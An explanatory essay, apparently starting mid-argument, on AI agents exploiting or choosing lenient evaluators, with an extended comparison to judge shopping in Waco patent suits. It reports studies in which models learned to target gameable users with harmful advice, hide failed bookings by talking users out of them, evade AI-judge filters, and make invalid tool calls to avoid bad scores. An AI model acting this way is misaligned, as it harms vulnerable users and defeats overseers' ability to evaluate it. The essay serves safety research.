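The model in these experiments never chose its evaluator, so taking away that choice can't prevent this kind of exploitation. Hiding the evaluator's identity would help, and would complement drawing evaluators at random. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model are an exception, because their messages can reveal who they are.

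### How small a cue is enough

The task was easy because the background notes made it almost explicit which users were gullible. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable.

In one test, the notes about users differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red, and might own a lucky red armband, while the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users faster from this cue than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with users described as gullible, so it tries fewer harmful replies and has fewer to learn from. The colour test also shows that the model doesn't need a prior understanding of vulnerability, only a cue that correlates with the ratings.

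In other tests, they removed the notes, so the model had only the user's messages. When the messages made it fairly clear which users were gameable, the model again learned faster than it had with the notes. When the signs were subtle, it struggled to distinguish users from a single message but had no trouble over two turns.

Finally, they gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It made many mistakes, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

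A model needs stronger evidence that a user is gameable when fewer users are. With the ratings in the invented example, an indulgent reply gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if they aren't, so it raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is at least 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue reaches that threshold when it is 1.2 times as common among gameable users as among others. If 2% are, it has to be about 59 times as common. Williams and colleagues also expect the share of gameable users to affect how often the model misclassifies users.

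The finding that a model can target 2% of users therefore comes from a test with strong cues, and the findings about subtle cues come from tests in which half the users were gameable. Neither shows that a model could pick out a rare group from subtle hints alone. Favourite colour, though arbitrary, was a strong cue because it separated the two groups completely, so it might have worked just as well if only 2% of users had been gameable.

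### How the remedies backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety training to every round, using examples from public datasets that teach models to avoid harmful answers. Even at 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy was working.

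The general tests were poor at detecting the problem, probably because they didn't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Training on gameable feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Developers can look for the behaviour by checking the model's replies to the kinds of users in its training, but outsiders rarely have those conversations.

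The other remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully
- the same question with a long list of principles
- a five-point scale of harm, with a strict cutoff
- the simple question again, but with the rejected conversations kept as examples of what not to do

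Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, which hid the error from them without an outright lie. The judge could see that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

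In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught the flagrant cases, but the model still learned to behave harmfully, apparently from the borderline conversations that passed. The judge acts as a second evaluator, so training favours replies that both please the user and pass the judge.

Reading the model's reasoning might help to catch such behaviour. When the researchers asked one of their trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but it often also showed a willingness to manipulate them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports similar rationalising in models rewarded for breaking their rules when a particular style of prompt appeared. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's answer, so a harmless-looking scratchpad wouldn't prove that a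 model treats everyone alike.

### What the simulations leave open

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, so their experiments show what happens when a model is trained on such users' feedback, but not how common such users are. Some settings were also contrived. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful option in the advice setting had a good experience. The researchers defend the settings as plausible for at least a minority of people, and say they aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

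Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research that found simulated users unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents. Jackson and colleagues give the same problem as a reason for training Cursor's coding model on real users' reactions. Williams and colleagues ran no trials with people, partly because exposing people to these models could be unethical. They instead cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

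Llama-3-8B is small by today's standards. The researchers repeated the four basic experiments with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and these also became more harmful, which supports the finding that models learn to exploit bad feedback. However, they didn't test these models on mixed populations, where the model has to tell users apart. They expect better optimisation to make the manipulation more effective. Larger models should be better at picking up cues, but if their safety training is also stronger, they may produce fewer of the harmful replies that training has to reinforce for the behaviour to develop.

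### Evidence from real users and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the whole experiment with real users or a current frontier model. Several have tested parts of it.

Real people sometimes reward conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the chatbot could disempower people in ways they would later regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. The study doesn't show that training on these ratings would make a model target anyone. But OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that user ratings can be a risky reward even without targeting.

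Newer models can also adapt to a person's weaknesses without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then gave it hidden instructions to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a \$420 refund and a \$150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund by default, but under the hidden instructions it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's money troubles as the reason.

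Fourteen of the models promoted the option they were given, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do it. Among the nine open models, a plain instruction to promote an option increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for those who said they were calm, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who said they had plenty. But customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the models, promoting the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so newer models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

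The operator set the goal in this study, so the models didn't learn from feedback that exploiting people would be rewarded. But the study adds to the doubts about filtering by AI judges. General-purpose models that Jiang and colleagues asked to tell exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk were right at most 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured manipulation in experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, but didn't train models on the participants' feedback either.

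#### Following the grader

A model that exploits its evaluators has to act on what they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second set reversed these preferences. If the first copy used the style more often than the second, the model was siding with the grader.

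Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their responses to the other authorities changed little. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

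The method also gave sensible results on a model known to exploit its rewards. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat at coding tasks, compared with 33 points for an ordinary version.

These models had beliefs about graders in general and didn't need to tell one grader from another. But if a model changes its behaviour to match what it expects the grader to reward, any clue about who is grading is useful to it.

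#### Avoiding judgement

Cursor's Composer, a deployed product, learned to avoid evaluation when the verdict would probably be bad, though it didn't find a lenient evaluator. Besides putting off risky edits by asking questions, it deliberately made invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail at a task. (A tool call is a request to do something such as read a file.) Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these failures never earned a bad score. The company fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

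Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with such tricks when it learns from real users, because people trying to get work done will notice and be dissatisfied. That argument is reasonable for broken code, but it is less reassuring for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because the users affected are the ones who give the best ratings.

### Do deployed agents pick the easier approver?

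An agent that makes payments or changes software often needs permission, and in a large organisation several people may be able to give it. A direct test of whether agents seek out lenient approvers would let an agent choose between a strict approver and a permissive one and record which it asked. No such test appears to exist, and the closest studies measure other things.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with several users who had different levels of authority. In one task, users gave conflicting instructions and the model had to decide which to follow. The best models chose correctly most of the time, but conflicts made nearly all models worse at carrying out the instructions. In another task, models had to protect confidential information from users who sometimes falsely claimed to have authorisation, and many leaked more as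 the conversation went on. In both tasks the requests came to the model, so it could not shop for permission. When scheduling meetings, the model did have to decide whom to ask, but it asked people about their availability, not for their approval.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether an agent stays loyal to the person it represents when dealing with someone whose interests may conflict with that person's. An agent could pass that test and still shop for approvers, since the person it represents may want an easy approver.

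*Bank-World* (2026) comes closer, because its simulated bank requires agents to get approval before making certain payments. Some agents paid without approval or paid more than the approved amount, but they were bypassing the approver, not looking for a more lenient one. Others paid slightly less than the approved amount, which suggests at least some of the failures were mistakes.

Many deployed agents may have little opportunity to choose their evaluator. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes three settings in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ask for approval, approve automatically, or give the agent full access. According to a survey cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), commercial agents often make people choose between approving many actions themselves and letting a language model decide. In such products, a person mostly chooses the approver through the settings, and a user tired of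 constant requests may well pick the more permissive option.

Agents that route requests to approvers would have more opportunity to exploit lenient ones. *FABRIC* (2025), a framework for generating synthetic data about agents, includes an invented workflow in which an agent scores possible approvers by criteria such as workload and company policy, may send a request elsewhere after a rejection, and learns from the outcomes. These criteria don't favour lenient approvers, but if the agent's designers counted each approval as a success, it would learn to send requests to whoever approves most often.

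Existing safeguards haven't been shown to prevent this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their user, found that most methods for resolving conflicts between several people in authority are still proposals. It also found no demonstration that current controls reliably stop an agent from acting on an invalid authorisation.

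Researchers could test for evaluator shopping directly by giving an agent two approvers with equal authority and expertise who reply equally fast, along with a record of each approver's past decisions. In half the trials, the agent would score a point for each approval. In the rest, it would score for correctly predicting whether an independent expert would allow the action, so approval would be worth no more to it than refusal. An agent that asked the permissive approver more often only when approvals earned points would be shopping. Swapping the approvers' names between trials would rule out a preference for a particular name.

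## What happened when litigants could choose their judge?

When patent owners could choose their judge, one judge in Waco, Texas, received about a quarter of all patent suits filed in the United States. In July 2022 his court began assigning judges at random, and new filings there fell by about 71%. The law and the courthouse stayed the same, but the chance of getting the favoured judge dropped, which made the change close to a test of how companies choose between judges. Nobody has yet run a similar test on AI agents by offering them a strict approver and a permissive one to see which they ask.

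### How a plaintiff picks a judge

Most federal lawsuits in the United States begin in one of 94 district courts, which together have more than 600 judges. Each court sets its own rules for assigning cases, but Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) report in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that nearly all use some form of random draw. Many districts have several divisions, though, and the draw usually includes only the judges who sit in the division where the plaintiff filed. A plaintiff who files in a division with one judge therefore usually knows in advance who will hear the case.

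Filing in such a division to get its judge is called judge shopping, a narrow form of forum shopping, which means choosing a favourable court. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026), a law review article, calls forum shopping an accepted litigation strategy, and defendants have ways to contest the plaintiff's choice. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, compares choosing a court that assigns cases to judges at random to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool. It compares choosing the judge to a prosecutor putting jurors on the panel.

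The best-known examples are political. In 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in the Amarillo division of the Northern District of Texas. Activists brought him cases of national importance, and in one he suspended approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. Such cases are too few and too different to show how much the choice of judge matters. Patent suits are easier to study because there are thousands of them.

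### One judge in Waco

Alan Albright had been a patent litigator for nearly two decades when he became a federal judge in the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He set up his chambers in Waco, which had an empty courthouse, becoming the only district judge in that division. He gave speeches and interviews to tell patent lawyers that he wanted their cases.

Patent owners can generally sue a US company only in a district where it has an established place of business, or in the state where it is incorporated. The Western District covers more than 50 counties and includes Austin, a technology hub. The restriction applies to the district as a whole, so a plaintiff could use a company's Austin office as the basis for filing suit 100 miles away in Waco.

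Albright's standard timetable scheduled a trial about 18 months into the case. This helped plaintiffs because a defendant can also ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US patent office, to cancel the patent. The board takes about 18 months and has often refused to review a patent if the trial would come first. A patent owner who chose Albright could therefore keep a second evaluator from reviewing the patent. Lawyers also believed that he rarely paused cases to wait for the board, ruled that an invention was of a kind nobody can patent, or transferred cases to other courts. If they were right, even a defendant with a strong case faced high costs in Waco and had a reason to settle.

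In the year before Albright arrived, the whole district received 17 patent suits per quarter, three of them in Waco. Over the next three years the district received about 140 per quarter, and he heard almost all of them. Waco's share of all US patent suits passed 20% in 2020 and reached 25% in 2021. If every federal district judge had received an equal number, his share would have been less than 0.2%.

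### What the lottery changed

In November 2021, senior members of a Senate subcommittee complained to the Chief Justice about the concentration of patent suits in the district. On July 25, 2022, before Congress had proposed any legislation, the district's chief judge ordered the court to draw a judge for each new Waco patent suit from the district's twelve active judges. The order created a natural experiment, in which researchers could measure the effect of one abrupt change that they hadn't arranged.

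Ganglmair and colleagues found that after the order, Albright's share of Waco's new, unrelated patent suits fell from 100% to an average of 11% a month. They also compared monthly filings in the Western District with those in other district courts, to allow for changes that affected them all. They estimated that the order reduced new filings in the district by nearly 54 suits a month, from an average of 76 to 22.

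Other explanations for the fall don't fit well. The jump in filings in June 2022 came from a single group of companies, so it probably doesn't mean that plaintiffs in general knew about the order and hurried to file before it. Without that group's suits, the estimated fall is still about 48 a month. Plaintiffs didn't switch to Austin or the district's other divisions either. If some moved to the comparison courts, the fall would look only slightly larger than it was, because even all 54 suits, spread over the 78 other courts in the sample, would add less than one a month to each.

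The figures come from a December 2024 draft. The journal version, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), also reports that after the lottery began, fewer plaintiffs filed in the district, and those who still filed there did so less often.

#### Who left

Non-practising entities, companies that specialise in enforcing patents rather than making products, had filed about 80% of the suits in Waco. After the order, their filings fell by about 72%, almost exactly as much as filings overall. The patents changed more than the kind of plaintiff did. Patents in the later suits belonged to smaller families, meaning groups of related patents that often cover the same invention in several countries, and had gone through fewer repeat rounds of examination. Ganglmair and colleagues treat a small family as a sign of lower value and few repeat rounds as a sign of a stronger patent. The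 suits that disappeared therefore tended to involve valuable but weak patents, although several other measures of value and strength showed no clear difference.

Their model explains why the owners of such patents would care most about the judge. The expected payoff from taking a suit to trial is

$$\pi = \omega W - (1-\omega)\,\mu N - c$$

where $\omega$ is the plaintiff's chance of winning, $W$ is the award, and $c$ is the plaintiff's legal costs. $N$ is what the plaintiff would lose if the patent were declared invalid, and $\mu$ is the chance that this happens when the plaintiff loses. To illustrate the model, Ganglmair and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1/8 under Albright and 1/4 under other judges. A plaintiff who gets Albright with probability $\rho$ then faces

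$$\mu = \frac{\rho}{8} + \frac{1-\rho}{4}$$

Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning \$4 million, would spend \$1 million on the case, and would lose \$9 million if its patent were invalidated.

| Chance of getting Albright | Chance that a defeat also ends the patent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | \$437,500 |
| 25% | 21.9% | \$15,600 |
| 10% | 23.8% | –\$68,750 |
| 0% | 25% | –\$125,000 |

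The suit is worth bringing if Albright is certain to hear it, but not if the chance is one in ten, and a defendant who knows this has no reason to settle. Unless another court offers a larger award, the plaintiff has nowhere better to file and gives up. By contrast, a plaintiff who wouldn't mind losing the patent gains nothing from Albright in this model and has no reason to leave when the lottery starts.

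It is uncertain how many plaintiffs gave up suing. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear rise in other courts, either in suits by the plaintiffs who had left Waco or in suits over the patents that had been at issue there. This suggests that most of the missing suits were never filed. But in *Welcome to Waco!*, a study of the earlier surge, Helmers and Love (2025) estimated that only about a third of the district's patent suits under Albright would not have been filed without him, and that the rest would have gone to other courts. If the same proportions held when the suits left Waco, about 36 of the 54 missing suits a month moved to other courts, which should have produced some detectable rise there.

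#### The related-case exception

The lottery didn't cover every suit. Courts commonly send closely related cases to the same judge so that two judges don't have to learn the same dispute. If Albright already had a pending case about a patent, another suit by the same plaintiff over that patent went directly to him. RPX, a company that sells patent data, reported in *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* that total filings partly recovered after an initial drop, and named his disproportionate share of the cases as one of the main reasons.

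Albright's 11% share excludes these related cases because Ganglmair and colleagues wanted to see how plaintiffs behaved when they couldn't be sure which judge they would get. Little had changed for plaintiffs who already had a suit before Albright, since they could sue another company over the same patent and get him again. The exception depended on which patents the plaintiff chose to assert.

Ganglmair and colleagues expected related cases to dwindle as the older suits ended. Later reporting is consistent with that prediction but doesn't prove it. Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* reports that Albright was no longer even his district's leading patent judge by the time he was preparing to leave in summer 2026. Mishra (2026) reports in *The IP Lounge* that he has since returned to private practice.

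### What the plaintiffs were shopping for

While plaintiffs could choose Albright, nobody could tell how much of what happened in his courtroom was due to him. Plaintiffs with weak patents may have picked him, in which case his cases would have differed from other judges' whatever he did. The same problem arose in a long dispute about bankruptcy courts. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016), a study of courts that compete for cases, describes how large bankrupt companies flocked to Delaware in the 1990s. Of the companies that reorganised there between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% elsewhere. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki blamed Delaware's judges for approving whatever the companies proposed. Other scholars replied that companies likely to fail anyway had chosen Delaware because it was quick and cheap.

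A developer who compares evaluators' approval rates has the same problem if an agent chose which work each evaluator saw, since the rates may differ because the work did. Assigning work at random removes this problem, because each evaluator then gets a similar mix. Ganglmair and colleagues used new suits filed after July 2022 to compare Albright with the other judges.

| | Albright | Other judges |
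|---|---|---|
| New cases | 34 | 164 |
| Average days until scheduled trial | 718 | 856 |
| Average days until scheduled hearing on the patent's meaning | 343 | 395 |
| Cases with a request to pause for the patent board | 0 | 3 |
| Cases with a request to rule the invention unpatentable in kind | 0 | 4 |
| Share of cases settled | 85% | 87% |

The clearest difference is speed. After adjusting for when each suit began, Ganglmair et al. estimate that Albright scheduled trials 212 days sooner than his colleagues, though only 27 cases had a scheduled trial date.

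They also report that defendants made significantly fewer of both kinds of request in Albright's cases, presumably because they expected him to refuse. The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If his defendants had made these requests exactly as often as other judges' defendants, there would still be a 53% chance of seeing no requests to pause in 34 cases, and a 43% chance of seeing none of the other kind. The sample also may not be perfectly random. Albright has 17% of its cases, whereas an even draw among ten to twelve judges would give him 8% to 10%, so it may include a few related cases.

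Plaintiffs, then, could most clearly count on the timetable. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* finds that litigants in other areas of law also shop for favourable procedures, as well as for judges who share their views. An evaluator favoured for procedure is harder to detect. An auditor comparing the judges' settlement rates would have found almost no difference, and nothing to explain why a quarter of the country's patent suits had gone to Waco. The terms of those settlements, which are usually confidential, may well have differed. Similarly, an approver who rejects as much work as anyone else could still attract an agent by deciding before a second reviewer has time to look.

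### When judges want the work

Klerman and Reilly argue that some judges adapt to being chosen, rather than merely having habits that plaintiffs happen to like. They use the term "forum selling" for all efforts to attract litigation to a court. The plaintiff usually decides where to file, so a judge who wants more cases has an incentive to adopt rules that plaintiffs like, even if those rules make the outcome less fair or accurate.

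Their main example is the Eastern District of Texas, which has no big cities or technology companies but attracted over a quarter of US patent suits in 2014 and nearly half in early 2015. They say that its judges adjusted the rules on scheduling, transfers and evidence to favour patent owners, probably for prestige and to help the local economy. The judges did this mostly through decisions that higher courts seldom review, because appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on how to run a case and most cases settle before anyone can appeal.

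Federal judges have life tenure and don't earn more by hearing more cases. Gugliuzza and Anderson argue that these judges respond to other incentives, some of which may be praiseworthy. The pressure to attract work is stronger when decision-makers earn more by doing so, and Klerman and Reilly give two examples.

Until 1799, English common law judges received part of their income from litigants' fees, and plaintiffs could take most disputes over property, contracts and injuries to any of three courts. The judges of one of these courts, King's Bench, made oral contracts easier to enforce and created faster ways to recover property. King's Bench grew from a minor court into the dominant one.

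The second example is closer to the position of a paid annotator. Since 1999, anyone who registers a domain name has had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner objects. The trademark owner picks the company that runs the arbitration and pays its fees, and in most cases that company picks the arbitrator. Two companies soon dominated the market, and early research found that trademark owners won more often with them. A third company, where owners won less often, left the market in under two years. In mid-2001 one of the leaders issued eleven press releases, ten of which advertised victories for trademark owners. The companies' lists of arbitrators were similar, but the leaders gave more cases to arbitrators who tended to side with the trademark owner.

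A later statistical study concluded that the successful companies won business by being efficient rather than biased. Klerman and Reilly find this hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, but they would like other researchers to re-analyse the data.

Annotators and reviewers who are paid per task can face the same incentive. If the team whose model they judge chooses who gets the next batch, a reviewer who notices that approvals bring more work has a reason to approve without being offered a bribe. Even if no reviewer becomes more lenient, the strict ones get less work and may drop out. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced a similar incentive because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. A company that charges for each use of an AI judge also has income to protect, though the judge itself does not.

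Letting an agent choose its evaluators also magnifies the effect of a few compliant ones. In a pool of 100 reviewers, one who starts approving everything affects about 1% of the work if a lottery assigns it, but could affect all of it if the agent chooses the reviewer. This is why Klerman and Reilly think a few motivated judges can distort a whole area of law. A developer therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that most evaluators are honest.

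Paying evaluators per task doesn't encourage them to slant their answers if those answers don't affect who gets the next task. Klerman and Reilly suggest assigning domain-name disputes to arbitration companies at random, perhaps after each side has vetoed one or two. People accused by trademark owners would then veto companies known for favouring the owners, so a reputation for fairness would bring a company more cases.

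### Attempts to stop it

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, advised district courts to avoid rules that make it likely a particular judge will get a case. At a minimum, it wanted them to draw judges from the whole district when a suit seeks to block or enforce a law or policy across a state or the country. The guidance isn't binding, because US law lets each court decide how to assign its cases. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined within weeks. Its chief judge told Congress that the judges' consensus was to change nothing for now.

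The specific recommendation on statewide and nationwide suits also left out ordinary patent cases. In *Judge Shopping Policy Selectively Targets Political Lawsuits* (Shapiro and Castle, 2024), the law professor Paul Gugliuzza called this "pretty ironic" because the discussion had started with patents and judge shopping was far more common in patent cases than in any other area.

In September 2026, the Northern District still assigned cases by division, and some divisions still had a single judge. KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) describes the district as a long-standing destination for conservative groups, and increasingly for the US Justice Department. In an interview in that article, *New York Times* reporter Mattathias Schwartz pointed out that the Trump administration objects to single judges deciding national policy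 when it loses, but seeks them out in North Texas.

Daniel and Alex Klerman studied lawsuits over the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. According to their abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservatives shopped for individual judges. The Brennan Center's partial explanation is that most single-judge divisions have conservative judges, so liberals have fewer opportunities to choose a sympathetic judge. The Klermans conclude from limited evidence that neither the 2024 guidance nor *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted judges' power to block policies nationwide, has worked.

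Voluntary guidance could fail even if most courts followed it, because a plaintiff who wants to block a federal policy needs only one court with a predictable judge. The courts that attract such plaintiffs may also be the least willing to change. The Klermans therefore recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to curb judge shopping. The Fair Courts Act of 2023 would have capped any judge's chance of receiving a given case at 25%. A 2024 bill, the End Judge Shopping Act, would have made the Judicial Conference's rule for statewide and nationwide cases compulsory. In 2026 a Republican senator introduced another bill, but according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*, court observers doubt it would make much difference.

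The Waco results support limiting predictability, but they don't show that a 25% cap is low enough, because Albright's share of new cases fell to 11%, less than half the cap. The invented plaintiff with the \$9 million patent would still sue with a 25% chance of getting him, and would give up only if that chance fell below about 22%. The right cap depends on how much plaintiffs gain from a favourable judge.

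Random assignment also does little if all the judges in the pool favour the same side. Klerman and Reilly made this point about Delaware, which had always assigned patent cases at random among its four judges but may still have been one of the courts competing for them. They preferred to limit plaintiffs' choice of court. But a rule that limits the choice of district can still let plaintiffs choose a division within it, as Waco shows. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* doubts that reforming particular courts or areas of law will end judge shopping, and suggests that the only realistic solution may be to give both sides some ability to shop.

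### The case for choice

Letting people choose where to sue can keep their cases close to home. In *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed*, Ho (2024), a federal appeals judge who criticizes the new policy, argues that drawing judges at random from a whole district would send people to judges hundreds of miles away. Someone in Midland, Texas, for example, could expect to face a judge from Austin, San Antonio or El Paso, where most of the Western District's 17 judges live. This objection is stronger for local disputes than for challenges to national policies, which affect people everywhere. The 2024 guidance was mainly about such challenges.

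Choice can also send cases to experts. Albright knew patent law far better than most judges, and he moved cases along quickly. According to Ganglmair and colleagues, the lottery replaced fast decisions by a possibly biased expert with slower decisions by judges who were possibly less biased but knew less about the subject. They don't measure which judges decided more accurately, so their results don't show that the change was worthwhile. A developer who stops an agent from choosing reviewers may also lose expertise, if the agent was sometimes right about who understood the work.

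Competition for cases may give judges a reason to do their jobs better. Adam Smith thought it had made English courts faster, and even LoPucki, who condemned the competition for bankruptcy cases, conceded it had made judges more accessible and predictable. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville write that supporters of competition say it improves access to the courts, but that the debate has overlooked people who can't choose where their case is heard. They ask whether judges make more mistakes in these people's cases when forum shopping by others has overloaded them with work.

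If most judges lean too far towards defendants, allowing plaintiffs to choose could also correct the balance. Klerman and Reilly accept the logic but don't think it fits their examples. They say most commentators believed that US patent law already favoured patent owners too much, so a court that favoured them further made matters worse. The argument depends on knowing which way the average evaluator errs. A developer who knew that could correct for it directly, without relying on an agent's self-interest.

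The case for letting litigants choose their court is strongest when both sides choose together. Companies that sign a contract often agree in advance which court will hear any dispute. Neither knows who will sue, so both want a court that is fair and efficient. New York has attracted much of this business with expert commercial judges and streamlined procedures that favour neither side. Klerman and Reilly conclude that competition between courts may be good when the parties choose together, but is very likely to be bad when the plaintiff chooses alone. A learning agent that picks its own evaluator is in the position of a plaintiff who chooses alone.

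### From courts to learning systems

Plaintiffs and learning agents can both exploit a choice of evaluator when the evaluators differ predictably and the chooser has a stake in the answer. In Waco, a faster timetable was enough to attract hundreds of patent suits, even without a guarantee that the judge would rule for the patent owners.

Many litigants seem to have stopped suing when they could no longer choose their judge, rather than accept a random one. An agent that loses its favourite approver might likewise stop asking for approval. Cursor's Composer similarly avoided bad scores by making invalid tool calls. A developer who starts assigning approvers at random should therefore track how many requests the agent makes, as well as how many are approved.

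The comparison is weaker on safeguards. A patent suit has a defendant who wants to win as much as the plaintiff does and can challenge the choice of court. An appeals court forcefully reversed Albright's refusals to transfer a case several times. When an agent sends a preference query to a lenient evaluator, there is usually no opposing party to object, and no higher evaluator reviews the answer unless the developers have arranged for one. An agent can also ask the same evaluators thousands of questions and learn their habits much faster than a litigant could.

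Judges also differ from some evaluators in that they are supposed to apply law that exists independently of them. When two judges disagree about a patent, an appeals court can say which one was wrong. Some evaluators, such as a pharmacist who checks a dose, are held to a similar standard. But when the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example adopts whichever career a parent names, no appeal is possible, because the parent's answer determines what counts as success. A plaintiff who shops for a judge wants the same thing before and after the ruling, while a learner that shops for an evaluator may come away with a different goal. It will then use that goal to judge everything it does next, including whom to ask.

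## What does naming the evaluator in advance guarantee?

Naming the evaluator in advance stops an agent from profiting by choosing one person over another. It doesn't always stop the agent from influencing what that person says, or from avoiding the question altogether. Much depends on what exactly the developers fix, because "fixed assignment" can mean three different arrangements. For the child deciding between banking and medicine, they are:

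- Required asking: the child must put the question to its mother.
- A counterfactual definition: the right career is whatever the mother would have said if the child had followed a default plan, such as walking straight up to her and asking.
- A panel definition: both parents' answers together determine the right career, so one parent's answer is only evidence about it.

### Requiring the agent to ask one person

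If the child can only ask its mother, it has no way to rig her answer. The guarantee can disappear once the child has a second option, such as asking a leading question. Suppose the mother is equally likely to give either answer if asked neutrally, so the child expects 5.5 points, but a leading question would raise the chance of "banker" to 80%. The child would then expect 8.2 points from the leading question, so it asks that one.

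Everitt and colleagues imagine two agents that consult the person they are supposed to consult but influence that person's answers. One is a robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds. It assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxurious comforts in the afterlife, and it treats the predictable reply as feedback. The other gives its user unlimited access to a drug that makes people approve of anything.

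The guarantee also depends on the agent being required to ask. Suppose only the mother may answer, but the child can skip the question, which leaves its goal halfway between the two careers. If the child knows she will say "doctor", it expects 1 point if it asks and 5.5 if it doesn't. The delivery robot that took a detour around a restaurant had only one user to consult, and it still gained by avoiding him.

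Requiring the agent to ask is therefore most useful when the developers also control how the question is worded and what the agent can do before asking it. Even then, the agent's work can sway the evaluator, as when a chatbot flatters the person who will rate its reply.

### Defining the goal by what somebody would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual definition with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that function is. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. A third agent is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

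To turn this into a formula, the designers choose a default policy, $\pi$, which the agent doesn't have to follow. For each environment $\mu$, the probability of a reward function $R$ is then

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The formula takes the histories that the default policy could have produced in that environment and averages the probabilities that the original learning rule, $\rho$, would have given the reward functions after each one. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so each environment has fixed probabilities for the reward functions. This makes the process uninfluenceable, and the construction works on any learning process, however riggable.

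If the default is to ask the mother, banking is the right career whenever she would say "banker", even if the father would say "doctor". The father's answer counts only as evidence of what the mother would have said.

An earlier version appears in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). There, the agent uses everything it has seen to infer the state it started in. It then works out how likely some event, such as a particular verdict, would have been from that state under the default policy. The paper proves that an agent can't rig a goal defined this way.

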